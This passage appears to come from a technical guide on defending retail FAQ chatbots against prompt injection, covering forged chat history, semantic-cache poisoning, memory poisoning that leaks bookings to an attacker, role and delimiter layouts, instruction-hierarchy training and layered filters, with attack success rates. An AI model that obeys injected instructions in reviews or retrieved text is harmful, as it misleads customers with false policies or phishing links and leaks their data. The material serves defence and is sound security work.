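The models also differed more than the averages show. The 60% for forged system messages with the hardened prompt is the average of three models that revealed the prompt in all ten runs and two that never did. Google's three models produced 25 of the 31 successes with user messages under the basic prompt. All 11 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current models, but the plugin lacks the check however new the model is.

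As with other direct injection, the operator is the main victim. The shop pays for the attacker's use of the model, and someone could publish a screenshot in which its assistant promises a full refund. The shop would have trouble showing what happened, because the vulnerable plugins' dashboards recorded the original greeting even when an attacker had replaced it, and left out system messages.

### How the plugin makers responded

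Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw to the makers of all eight plugins in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had moved message handling to its server and introduced stricter prompt templates. These explicitly ban coding, probably because customers had reported real abuse.

The maker of the second most popular plugin acknowledged the problem but said that some customers' workflows rely on modifying messages. It changed the software to log a warning when it detects a forgery. The study reports no fix for forged history in the other six plugins. In April 2025, the seven plugins without a fix were on roughly 5,700 websites.

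### Storing or restricting the history

The most direct fix is to store the conversation on the server. The browser then sends only the new message and a session identifier, and the server adds the history from its own records. The identifier has to be long and random, or one visitor could guess another's and continue their chat. The shop has to store what customers type, but it can delete each conversation after, say, half an hour of inactivity. A plugin can also leave storage to the model provider, as long as the server decides which stored conversation belongs to which visitor. Most shops already have a database behind their website, so storing conversations there is usually their best choice.

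A server without storage can refuse all role labels from the browser, add the system prompt itself, and treat everything the browser sends as user text. A visitor can still claim that the assistant promised a refund, but they could have typed that claim anyway. Forged history then becomes ordinary direct injection, which succeeded much less often in most of the experiments. Blocking only the system label is not enough, since forged assistant messages revealed the hardened prompt in 38% of runs.

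The simplest version of this control keeps the visitor's earlier questions and drops the assistant's replies. The model can still interpret "And if I've opened the box?" if the previous question was about returning a kettle, but not "What does the second option cost?", because the options were in a dropped reply.

If an assistant drops the conversation history, attackers can't forge it, a corrupted reply can't influence later ones, and each request is shorter and cheaper. But every follow-up question then has to make sense by itself, which customers used to other chatbots won't expect. A note above the text box asking for complete questions might help. How much an operator loses depends on how often its visitors ask follow-ups, which it can estimate by reading a few hundred past chats. An assistant that only picks from a list of approved answers probably loses less than one that holds a conversation.

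### Signing the history

The browser can also keep the full history if the server is able to detect changes. Kaya and colleagues suggest signing legitimate messages with a secret that stays on the server. They don't set out a full scheme, but a standard one would use a message authentication code (MAC). This is a function that computes a short string from a secret key and some data, and nobody without the key can produce the right string. The server gives message number n the signature

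s(n) = MAC(key; session, n, role, text, s(n−1))

Here "session" is a random identifier for the chat, and s(0) is a fixed starting value. The fields need clear boundaries so that a visitor can't move characters from one field to the next.

The browser sends back the earlier messages with their signatures, plus a new, unsigned question. The server recomputes each signature and rejects the request if any doesn't match the one sent. It then labels the new question "user", regardless of the label it arrived with. The server adds its own system prompt and calls the model. Finally, it signs the question and the reply and returns both to the browser.

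| Part of the signed data | Tampering it stops |
|---|---|
| Text | Rewriting an earlier message |
| Role | Sending an instruction as a user, then relabeling the signed message as the assistant's |
| Session | Inserting a message from another chat |
| Turn number | Presenting the end of a long chat as a complete short one |
| Previous signature | Deleting or reordering messages, or combining two versions of a chat |

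The message's role is easy to leave out of the signature, but it is probably the most important field to include. If the signature doesn't cover the role, a visitor could submit any instruction as a normal question, receive a valid signature for it, and send it back labeled as the assistant's message.

Including the previous signature in each new one stops a visitor from combining messages from different versions of a chat. A visitor can return to an earlier point and ask something different, which produces two signed versions of everything that follows. If each signature covered only its own message, the visitor could build a conversation from the most useful parts of both. The turn number is useful when the software sends only the last few messages to save tokens, because it shows how many are missing. It adds little when the server checks the whole chain from the start.

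None of this stops a visitor from resending an old, valid history. They could go back to a promising point and repeat a question until the model gave a bad answer. An expiry time in the signed data limits how long this works. To prevent it completely, the server has to store the latest turn number of each chat and reject anything older. That record is tiny, but the server is then no longer stateless, and it must handle visitors whose connection drops before the reply arrives. For a public FAQ chatbot, an expiry time is probably enough, because anyone can open a new chat and repeat a question.

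A valid signature proves only that a message passed through the server under that label, not that the message is harmless. If a visitor persuades the model to offer a discount, the server signs the offer as a genuine assistant message because the model did produce it. If a link from the hostile review ends up in a reply, the server signs that reply too, and the link goes back into the model's context with the customer's next question.

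### When one visitor's reply reaches others

Even an assistant with no memory across sessions may use a cache shared between visitors. A semantic cache stores questions with their replies. The software compares the vector of each new question with those of the stored questions, using the same cosine similarity as retrieval. If the score reaches a threshold, the visitor gets the stored reply and the operator doesn't pay for another call to the model. The best-known open-source version, GPTCache, uses a threshold of 0.8 by default, holds 1,000 entries and deletes the oldest when it is full. Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba offer semantic caching on their cloud platforms.

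An FAQ chatbot is a natural place for such a cache, since many customers ask the same things, though it is unclear how many shops use one. (Model providers also offer prompt caching, which saves the computation for repeated text but doesn't reuse replies.)

With a shared cache, a reply that one visitor has manipulated can go to anyone who later asks a similar question. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* that an ordinary user can do this deliberately. The attacker sends a common question with an added instruction or invented background that leads to a false answer. Because the message contains the common question, its vector stays close to that question's vector.

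The researchers made 500 attempts in each setting on their own installations, with 1,000 other questions already in the cache. On the three cloud services, 76% to 93% of attempts succeeded, depending on the wording. In a separate test on GPTCache, 96% of rephrasings of the target question also received the false reply.

These rates would probably be lower for a returns assistant, because the attacker in these tests controlled the whole prompt, while a shop's system prompt would block some of the false answers. The system prompt might not block invented background about the shop's own returns policy, because that is within the assistant's subject.

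Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, explain why the problem is hard to remove. A cryptographic hash, which computers use to identify data, changes completely when one character of the input changes, so an attacker can't approach a chosen value step by step. A semantic cache needs the opposite property because it is meant to treat similar questions as the same. They exploited this by adding a string of words to an unrelated malicious message until its vector came close enough to that of an ordinary question. In the stronger version of the attack, 87% of ordinary questions then received the planted reply.

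They also derive a lower bound on how often a cache gives wrong answers:

share of matches that are wrong ≥ 1 − (share of questions that the stored reply answers correctly) / (share of questions that match it)

If a stored reply is right for 20% of incoming questions but the cache returns it for 25%, at least a fifth of the customers who receive it get the wrong answer. This can happen without an attacker, because questions such as "Can I return an opened kettle?" and "Can I return an unopened kettle?" have similar vectors but may have different answers.

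Caches and forged history could increase each other's risks. A cache may match on the question alone, although the reply also depends on the history. An attacker could forge a history in which the operator has ended all returns, and then ask whether they can return a kettle. Such a cache would store the false reply under an ordinary question. Neither study tested this combination, but the attack wouldn't need a specially worded question.

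A cache also changes how many people a planted review affects. Suppose the model follows the kettle review in one out of ten replies. If the cache stores one of those replies, everyone who asks a similar question gets it until the entry disappears. A correct reply in the cache protects them from the review for as long as the entry lasts.

How long a cache entry lasts depends on the settings. Alibaba's default is ten seconds, so the attacker would have to repeat the message about 8,600 times a day to keep the entry in the cache, which Wu and colleagues estimate would cost $0.90. Low traffic can make the attack easier. On a website that gets 2,000 questions a month, a false reply would last at least two weeks in a GPTCache that holds 1,000 entries and deletes the oldest first.

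### Controls for shared caches

Giving each visitor a separate cache stops corrupted replies from spreading, but it also removes most of the savings, because a visitor rarely asks the same question twice. Zhang and colleagues tried a measure that keeps more of the savings. They added a secret string to every question before computing its vector, so that an attacker couldn't predict the vector exactly. The attack's hit rate started above 80%, and this reduced it by at most 21 percentage points.

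Filters that examine the attacker's question do poorly because the question can look normal. Wu and colleagues checked whether the stored reply was a plausible response to the new visitor's question. On their own attacks, this check had an F1 score of about 0.87, where F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and 1 is perfect. They warn that it works less well for open-ended questions. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same idea against attacks written to evade such filters, and 41% to 72% of the poisoned entries still reached the visitor.

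LaCache uses a small model to generate the first 20 tokens of a new reply, and gives the visitor the stored reply only if it begins similarly. In the main comparison, this reduced the share of poisoned entries that reached visitors from 80–97% to 0–14%, depending on the attack. LaCache still reused replies for 93% of harmless rephrased questions and kept an estimated 73–97% of the cache's savings.

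The check is weaker when the malicious content comes late in the reply. Liang and colleagues wrote attacks in which the model first answers correctly and then adds the malicious content, and 17% of these succeeded. A shop's chatbot could, for example, state the 30-day deadline correctly and then link to a fraudulent refund page.

LaCache's mathematical guarantee also doesn't cover false replies that closely resemble the true one. Liang and colleagues consider these harder to produce and of limited value to an attacker. That may be true in general, but changing "30 days" to "3 days" in a returns policy is a small edit that could cost a customer a refund.

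A small shop can avoid most of this by caching only answers its staff have checked and sending every other question to the model. If it also stores live replies, it should store only those to the first question of a chat, where there is no history to forge, and empty the cache whenever the policy or the knowledge base changes. A short expiry time reduces the damage from a wrong entry. Even staff-written answers need a high similarity threshold, or a customer asking about an opened kettle will get the answer for an unopened one.

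Wu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers. Alibaba confirmed the risk and said it would add a warning to its documentation. Amazon and Microsoft said they were still investigating.

### How lasting memory differs

Some assistants deliberately carry information about a user from one session to the next. Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant on Amazon's Bedrock platform to show how an attacker can exploit this. At the end of each session, a language model summarized the conversation, and the platform added the summary to the system instructions for the user's later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

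In one demonstration, an attacker persuaded a user to give the assistant a link to a web page with hidden instructions. Nothing unusual appeared in the chat, because the instructions targeted the conversation summary rather than the reply. The platform saved the summary with the instructions in it. When the user came back days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker's server.

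Unit 42 showed that the attack was possible with Amazon's optional protections switched off, but didn't measure how often it works. Amazon said its filter for prompt attacks protects effectively against it. Unit 42 agrees that the built-in protections can mitigate the attack, but advises developers not to rely on a single layer of defense.

If a customer pastes hostile text into a chat with the returns assistant, the text stops having an effect when the session ends, unless a shared cache stores a reply that it influenced. A poisoned cache entry can reach every customer who asks the same question, though it usually disappears sooner than poisoned memory, which affects one user for as long as the platform keeps it.

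## Marking retrieved text as data with roles, delimiters and training

When the customer asks about her opened kettle, the search retrieves both the returns policy and the hostile review. The shop's software then places the two passages in the context window, and how it does so affects whether the model follows the reviewer's instructions. The software can choose the message role, put markers around the passages or alter their text. How well these measures work depends largely on how the provider trained the model.

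### The same context laid out badly and well

Besides the system, user and assistant roles, model providers offer a tool role for text that a program has fetched, such as search results, and they train their models to give it the least authority. Text retrieved from the knowledge base fits this role well, even if the chatbot has no other tools.

Kaya and colleagues found that only one of the 15 plugins that scrape third-party text put retrieved passages in the tool role, through OpenAI's own search tool. Seven put them into system messages, four into assistant messages and three into user messages. The seven that used system messages included the two most popular plugins and together ran on nearly three-quarters of the websites in the April 2025 crawl. The researchers couldn't see the requests that most commercial plugins sent, so they asked the chatbots which role a passage had arrived under.

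The table shows two ways to lay out the kettle conversation.

| Part of the context | Bad layout | Better layout |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's instructions | System message | System message, plus a rule on how to treat search results |
| Returns policy | Added to the end of the system message | Tool message, between markers, with the label "staff" |
| Kettle review | Next paragraph of the same system message | Tool message, between its own markers, with the label "customer" |
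| Earlier question and reply | User and assistant messages | User and assistant messages |
| New question | User message | User message |

In the bad layout, the reviewer's sentences follow the shop's policy and carry the shop's authority. The better layout needs a carefully worded rule, because FAQ pages are full of commands meant for customers, such as "Send the kettle back in its box". If the rule were to ignore all instructions in the passages, the model could leave those steps out of its answer. The rule could instead be to report what the passages say about returns and ignore any text in them addressed to an assistant.

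Even then, the returns policy and the customer review have the same role. The role marks both as text the model should not take instructions from, but it doesn't show that only the policy determines which items the shop takes back. The passages also need the labels "staff" and "customer", which is possible only if the scraper recorded who wrote each one.

### Five ways of inserting a hostile comment

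Kaya and colleagues tested how much the layout matters. They used the same simulated water-bottle assistant, 11 models and three system prompts as in their experiments on forged history. An innocent user asked about a product, and the retrieved chunk contained a comment telling the assistant to search the web for a competing brand and summarize the results with links. The attack succeeded if the model searched for that brand and put links from the results in its reply.

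The researchers added the chunk to the end of the system prompt or inserted it as a separate message under one of the four roles. They tried each method with and without tags around it and ran every combination ten times per model.

| Where the retrieved text went | Tags around it | Basic prompt | Hardened prompt | Hardened, coding banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the system prompt | No | 41% | 35% | 32% |
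| End of the system prompt | Yes | 39% | 30% | 28% |
| Separate system message (OpenAI models only) | No | 38% | 24% | 24% |
| Separate system message (OpenAI models only) | Yes | 8% | 2% | 4% |
| Assistant message | No | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Assistant message | Yes | 18% | 21% | 18% |
| User message | No | 31% | 38% | 35% |
| User message | Yes | 24% | 31% | 32% |
| Tool message | No | 13% | 6% | 9% |
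| Tool message | Yes | 9% | 9% | 7% |

The tool role did best among the methods that the researchers could test on all 11 models. The good results for a tagged separate system message come only from the five OpenAI models, which responded well to tags in general. Without tags, these models followed the comment in 24–38% of runs when it came in a separate system message and 20–30% when it came at the end of the system prompt, so a separate message was no improvement.

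The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Under the tool role without tags, attacks succeeded in 31 of 330 runs, and 30 of those runs used GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven of the 11 models never followed the comment under the tool role.

Several of the more capable models did much worse when the text was part of the system prompt. With the basic prompt and no tags, Claude Sonnet 4 followed the comment in nine of ten runs when it came at the end of the system prompt, but in only one of ten under the tool role. OpenAI's o4-mini followed it in all ten runs in the system prompt and in none under the tool role. The smaller GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash never followed a comment at the end of the system prompt. Kaya and colleagues attribute this to the stronger models being better at following system instructions. Some small models may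 also have failed to finish the task, which required both a search and links. Either way, a shop that switches to a better model but keeps the text in the system prompt could become easier to attack.

Tags had mixed effects. The OpenAI models never followed the comment in 100 runs that combined tags, the tool role and either hardened prompt. Under the assistant role, however, tags increased the Gemini models' failures by a factor of about two or more, depending on the prompt. Hardening the system prompt could also increase failures. When the comment came in an untagged user message, GPT-4o never followed it with the basic prompt, but did so in nine of ten runs with the hardened one. An operator therefore has to test the whole configuration, because a change that helps one model can harm another.

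The returns assistant can't search the web, so these percentages don't measure how often it would repeat a false refund rule or pass on a reviewer's link. Those failures might be more common, since the model only has to change its wording. The attack was also fairly simple. The researchers wrote five versions and kept the one that worked best on some of the models. In a smaller test, blunter commands were sometimes about four times as effective.

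### Delimiters, marks and encodings

The tags in this experiment are delimiters, which mark where a passage begins and ends. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) compares delimiters with two stronger ways of marking untrusted text. Datamarking puts a special character between words, so the policy might read "Customers^may^return^opened^goods". Encoding rewrites the whole passage in a scheme such as base64, which a capable model can decode even though it looks like random letters and digits. In each case, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

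Researchers at Microsoft generated 1,000 documents, each containing a command to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized them without a defense, about 60% of the attacks succeeded. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, and delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3% and encoding to zero. On question answering, which is closer to an FAQ chatbot's job, attacks with datamarking in place still succeeded 8% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% against GPT-4.

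These are 2023 models, and the test counted an attack as successful only if it took over the reply completely, so a reply that summarized the document and also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack. Hines and colleagues report similar trends with a looser measure. The strict measure is a poor fit for a shop, because a reply that gives the correct 30-day deadline and then adds the reviewer's link could still harm the customer.

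They advise against relying on delimiters, because an attacker who learns the marker can write it into the text to make the passage appear to end early. A new random marker for every request makes this much harder. If the software draws k characters from a set of N, the chance of guessing the marker is

P(guess) = 1 / N^k

An attacker has a one in 3.2 million chance of guessing a random marker of five characters drawn from a set of 20. Hines and colleagues recommend assuming that attackers have seen the system prompt, which seems wise because many live chatbots revealed theirs to Kaya and colleagues. A random marker is still useful if attackers have seen the prompt, because the next request uses a different marker.

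Datamarking didn't reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on four standard benchmarks, but encoding reduced it badly on several. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most tasks. Hines and colleagues recommend using encoding only with the most capable models, and only after testing it on the intended task. For a returns assistant, datamarking is probably the better choice, because a single decoding mistake could give a customer the wrong deadline.

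It isn't clear why these methods work. Hines and colleagues wanted to make the source of each passage more obvious to the model, but they say they don't fully understand the effect. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that inserting a marker after every eight characters of an email worked mainly by breaking up the words of the injected command, which made the model less likely to read them as a command. The method would probably work poorly in some languages.

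People who adapt their attacks can also get past spotlighting. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), human participants produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. These are counts, not rates, but they show that the low attack success rates measured with a fixed set of attacks don't hold against someone who keeps trying.

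### Training models to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposes training models to rank instructions by role. System messages have the highest priority, followed by user messages, the model's own earlier outputs and finally tool results. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should accept a customer's request to switch to Spanish but refuse a request to sell a car for $1.

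The researchers generated training examples with compatible and conflicting instructions. For the compatible ones, they split a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts, placed the parts at different levels of priority, and trained the model to give the same answer as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority one. They treated every instruction in web search results as conflicting, and used a second model to write injections that fooled the first.

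Training GPT-3.5 Turbo this way improved its robustness by up to 63% on the main tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data. Describing the ranking in the system prompt was much less effective. The trained model also refused harmless requests more often in two tests where the researchers designed the requests to resemble attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected the model to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

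They advised developers to keep their own instructions in the system message and put third-party text in the user message. This is better than mixing the two, but the advice now looks dated because a later experiment by Kaya and colleagues found that user messages were among the worst places for retrieved text.

Two academic methods from the same year trained models to separate instructions from data altogether. *StruQ* (2024) describes software that sends the operator's prompt and the data to the model in separate sections, with reserved markers between them. A filter deletes these markers from the data, so an attacker can't imitate them, and training teaches the model to follow only the prompt section. *SecAlign* (2024) keeps this layout, but trains the model on pairs of answers. One answer, a, responds to the real instruction, and the other, b, responds to the injected one. The standard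 training formula for such pairs is

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) − log(π(b | x) / π₀(b | x))])

Here x is the input containing the injection, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model before training. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training penalizes a wrong preference. The loss falls as answer a becomes more likely relative to answer b than it was before training. SecAlign needed no human labeling, because a program can create an injection by pasting one task's instruction into another task's data. In one of its examples, the data for a coding task contains a question about dinosaurs.

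In the first evaluations, StruQ's developers reported that automatically optimized attacks had a success value of only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and SecAlign's reported zero. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) repeated the tests with more varied tasks and injections. The same type of attack then scored above 0.80 against StruQ on two benchmarks and 0.72 against SecAlign on one of them. Attacks tailored to each defense scored even higher. These optimized attacks need access to the model's internal calculations, which a hostile reviewer wouldn't have for a commercial model. The retest therefore suggests that the first evaluations were too narrow, but it is a weaker guide to the risk in a shop.

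Newer work builds on these methods. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) places the injection at random positions and uses the model's own answers as training targets, so that training changes less of its other behavior. The method adds no computation when the model answers. *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides data for training the most advanced models to follow the instruction hierarchy. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and gives more weight to violations near the top. With more levels, a shop could in principle rank its own policy above its customers' reviews, which a single tool role doesn't allow.

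Meta's SecAlign model has a separate "input" role for untrusted text. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) criticizes this as circular, because the application must find the suspicious text before it can label it, and finding it is the problem the defense is supposed to solve. The objection has less force for an FAQ chatbot, because the software can give everything from the knowledge base the "input" role without knowing which passages are hostile.

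Most shops can't train their own model, so they rent one from a provider. They benefit from the model's training only if their plugin uses the roles correctly.

### Recent models and planted links

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested goals closer to those of the hostile reviewer. It gave models a question and a passage containing the answer, and inserted a request to add a phishing link, advertise a product, falsely tell the user that their access was blocked, or fake a system error. The models needed no tools to comply. A second language model judged the replies. The table shows results for simple requests, with no tricks to make them more persuasive.

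| Model | Attack succeeded | Question answered correctly despite the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 65% |

The two percentages for a model can add up to more than 100 because a reply can answer the question correctly and also carry out the attacker's request. At least 51% of GPT-5's replies did both. A customer who checks the answer in such a reply against the returns policy would find nothing wrong with it, and might therefore trust the link.

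Newer models resist injected content somewhat better, but the provider matters more than the release date. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro was more vulnerable than the older GPT-4o mini. In Kaya and colleagues' experiment with older versions, Claude models were also the most resistant overall and Gemini models the least. The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently.

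These rates are far higher than the 6–13% for untagged text under the tool role in the water-bottle test. The layout probably explains part of the difference. Geng and colleagues describe the input as the instruction and the passage joined into one text, so the model has no role label to rely on. The injected requests are also less demanding than a web search. A shop that uses the tool role might see much lower rates for planted links, but neither study tested that combination.

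Geng and colleagues also built an attack that rewrites the injected text in ten styles, such as an author's note or a system update, and revises it according to how the defense responds. Averaged over 13 sets of tasks, it succeeded 99% of the time against a small open model without a defense, compared with 56% for the simple requests. SecAlign++, a later version of SecAlign, limited the success rate to 8–12% on three sets of questions about retrieved documents. But SecAlign++ also reduced accuracy when there was no attack, from 94% to 60% on the worst of the three sets. That would be a large loss for a shop where almost all questions are harmless.

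Training a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text helps least when the planted text contains none. In a separate test with documents that stated false facts, the attack succeeded 81% of the time without a defense and 58% with SecAlign++. The review's claim about kettles is this kind of attack. Moving the review to the tool role can keep the model from following instructions in it, but the role doesn't indicate whether the claim is true.

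### Whether a trained priority is a security boundary

Some of the evidence that training reduces the risk comes from Kaya and colleagues, who are independent of the model providers. The NCSC objects that such methods impose a distinction between instructions and data that the technology doesn't make. This objection is consistent with the evidence, because training can improve the average result without giving operators protection they can count on.

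*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) supports the objection with experiments. The researchers placed identical pieces of web text under five different role tags and trained a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal calculations, to tell the roles apart. Because the text was identical, the probe could learn only from the traces the tags left. The researchers then used the probe to see which role the model internally assigned to other text. When the tag and the writing style disagreed, the assigned role followed the style. The text's position, or a plain statement about who was speaking, could also mislead the model. The model might therefore give a review that sounds like a notice from the shop some of the shop's authority, even under the tool role.

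As with forged history, a model's trust in system messages helps the attacker when a plugin puts hostile text there. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that models learn this trust from both deliberate training and ordinary chat logs, in which the assistant almost always follows system messages. Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini's poor results with text at the end of the system prompt fit this explanation.

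For the returns assistant, the objection is persuasive because the attacker can practice. The reviewer can ask the public chatbot about kettles, see whether the attack worked, edit the review and try again after the next scrape. Suppose that each new wording has an independent 2% chance of working reliably. After 50 attempts, the reviewer has a 64% chance of having found one that does:

P(at least one works) = 1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

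Frequent scraping speeds this up, while a delay for new reviews slows it down. The shop should still use the tool role, since it takes little effort and blocks many unsophisticated attempts. But it shouldn't rely on the role to protect statements that must be correct.

### How much text to admit

The shop can also limit how much retrieved text reaches the model. If only the top three passages are included, the model never receives a kettle review that ranks fourth. The same limit would exclude a genuine exception to the returns policy that ranked fourth, so the shop should check common questions before lowering it. A minimum similarity score may work better than a fixed number of passages, because the model then receives one passage for an easy question and several for a complicated one.

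A cap on passage length offers less protection. The comment in the water-bottle test had fewer than 30 words, so it could fit in any passage long enough to state a returns policy. However, shorter passages make a review less likely to enter the context merely because it was next to a relevant product description.

Adding more genuine text does not reliably stop an injection from working. In Geng and colleagues' tests without a defense, simple injected requests succeeded 50% of the time on one set of questions with short retrieved documents and 14% of the time on a version with long ones. But they succeeded at least 80% of the time on two sets of long documents that the model had to summarize. The adaptive attack succeeded almost every time with both short and long documents.

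How long a passage stays in the context may matter more than its length. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that use several tools in a row and keep every result. In tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the injection arrived with the first result, 15% with the second and 6% with the third. The model rereads an early injection at every later step and has more steps left in which to act on it. Similarly, if an FAQ chatbot keeps old passages in its history, the model rereads any injection in them when the customer asks a follow-up, and could act on it then. The software can drop the passages after each reply, keep only the questions and answers, and search again for the next question.

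Wen and colleagues go further by keeping raw outside text away from the main model. A separate call to the model reads the text and returns only values in a predefined format, which ordinary code checks. This isolation alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.19% in their tests with agents. In a returns assistant, the separate call could fill in only two fields: whether the shop accepts the item and within how many days. The reviewer's link would not fit in either field, but a false "no" would still pass the check.

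## Filters before and after the model, and how to test them

The shop can also put filters around the model: separate programs that inspect text and decide whether to let it through. A filter can check the customer's question before the model receives it, the retrieved passages before they enter the context window, or the finished reply before the customer sees it. Filters work with any provider's model and don't depend on that model respecting message roles. However, every filter misses some attacks and blocks some harmless text.

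### How the common filters work

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support assistant with filters at all three points. The filters include most of the common types.

A pattern-matching filter compares each message with a list of phrases from known attacks, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. It first undoes simple disguises like unusual characters, extra spaces and base64 encoding. Depending on how likely the match is to be an attack, the filter lets the message through with a warning attached, replaces the matching words with a placeholder, or blocks the message and shows a standard refusal. The filter takes about two milliseconds, but it only catches wordings that resemble those on the list.

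A classifier learns from labeled examples of attacks and harmless messages. It gives each new message a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the message is an attack. Ahmed and colleagues use two thresholds. They block messages that score above the higher one, and messages that score between the two continue with a warning that a later filter can use. Lower thresholds catch more attacks but also block more harmless messages from customers.

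A passage scanner checks the text that the search retrieved. The scanner in this design uses a shorter list of patterns, limited to phrases that override instructions or give the model a new role. It either drops a matching passage or marks it as suspicious. The software also labels each part of the context by its source and tells the model which source has priority. (The relevance filter of Phan and colleagues works at the same point but doesn't look for attacks.)

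The output check examines the model's reply and blocks it if its vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 to the system prompt's, which suggests a leak. It also blocks replies that contain phrases typical of a model that has accepted a new role, and replies that Llama Guard 2, a classifier for harmful content, scores at 0.5 or higher. Finally, it compares the reply with a sample written in the assistant's normal voice and sends it to a human reviewer if the two differ too much. Few small shops have someone available to review replies while customers wait.

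An output check can stop an attack regardless of how it entered the context, but it only finds the problems it looks for. If the hostile review makes the returns assistant falsely say that the shop doesn't take kettles back, the reply would probably pass every check in this design, because it is polite and on topic, reveals nothing about the system prompt and contains nothing a harmful-content classifier would flag. A check on links would catch the reviewer's web address but not the false refusal.

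### A support assistant with three layers

Ahmed and colleagues group these filters into three layers, for the question, the retrieved passages and the reply. They tested the filters on an assistant with 500 documents from public product documentation and FAQs, which retrieved three passages per question. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all now old models. The test set contained 284 attacks, 184 in the user's message and 100 in documents, and 224 harmless questions.

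Averaged over the three models, the layers reduced the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. On a data-center graphics processor, they added a median of 61 milliseconds to each reply, a delay few customers would notice. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source filter system, allowed 35.1% of the attacks in the same test and had a false positive rate of 8.4%.

The researchers also tried every combination of layers. The last column of the table, which isn't from the study, shows the attack success rate to expect if each layer stopped the same share of attacks regardless of what the other layers did.

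| Layers in use | Attack success rate | False positive rate | Success rate expected if layers were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.0% | n/a |
| Question | 44.2% | 5.1% | n/a |
| Passages | 51.8% | 1.3% | n/a |
| Reply | 38.6% | 6.7% | n/a |
| Question and passages | 31.5% | 5.8% | 32.1% |
| Question and reply | 26.7% | 6.9% | 23.9% |
| Passages and reply | 22.4% | 7.4% | 28.0% |
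| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% | 17.3% |

With all three layers on, 32 attacks still succeeded. Twelve used new wording that the question filter didn't recognize. Eight were in documents and worded as hints instead of commands, such as a remark in parentheses in an FAQ entry suggesting a different style of reply. Seven changed the reply too little for the output check to detect. The researchers attribute the last five to instructions spread over several messages, which is odd because they say they tested each attack as a single message.

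### How far to trust the result

Ahmed and colleagues claim that the layers' combined effect exceeds the sum of their individual contributions. Their own figures contradict this. Used alone, the three layers reduce the success rate by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 percentage points, which adds up to 79.6. Together they reduce it by 60.1 points. (A reduction of 79.6 points would be impossible when only 71.4% of attacks succeed to begin with.)

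The layers do beat the independent case:

71.4% × (44.2 / 71.4) × (51.8 / 71.4) × (38.6 / 71.4) ≈ 17.3%

The likely reason is that the question filter and the passage scanner cover different attacks. The scanner targets attacks hidden in retrieved documents, which the question filter doesn't check. The question and reply filters overlap more, and together they do slightly worse than independent filters would.

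The false positive rate of 4.8% for all three layers is hard to explain. A harmless question counts as a false positive if any layer blocks or alters it, so adding a layer shouldn't lower the rate. The question filter alone has a rate of 5.1% and the other two layers together have 7.4%, so the rate for all three should be at least 7.4%. Ahmed and colleagues say that the passage layer keeps attacks from reaching the output check, which then raises fewer false alarms. But they measured false positives on harmless questions, where there were no attacks.

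The test also favors the output check, because it uses the same tools to block replies and to judge whether an attack succeeded. A reply counts as a leak of the system prompt if its similarity to the prompt is at least 0.85, and the filter blocks replies at the same threshold. If a reply leaked the prompt in different words and scored 0.8, the filter would let it through and the test would record a failed attack. Llama Guard 2 is likewise both the filter and the judge for harmful content.

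There are problems with the data too. The researchers describe 612 attacks from public collections, 188 written by hand and 1,440 paraphrases of these, which makes 2,240. Their table lists 2,840, and the paper doesn't explain the other 600. They made up to two paraphrases of each attack with GPT-4o before splitting the data into training, validation and test sets, and don't mention keeping the versions of one attack together. If they split the data at random, with 80% going to training, a test attack with two other versions would have a 96% chance of sharing at least one with the training set:

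1 − 0.2² = 0.96

The question filter may therefore have learned from attacks very similar to those it was tested on. Even without these problems, a test of 284 attacks has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

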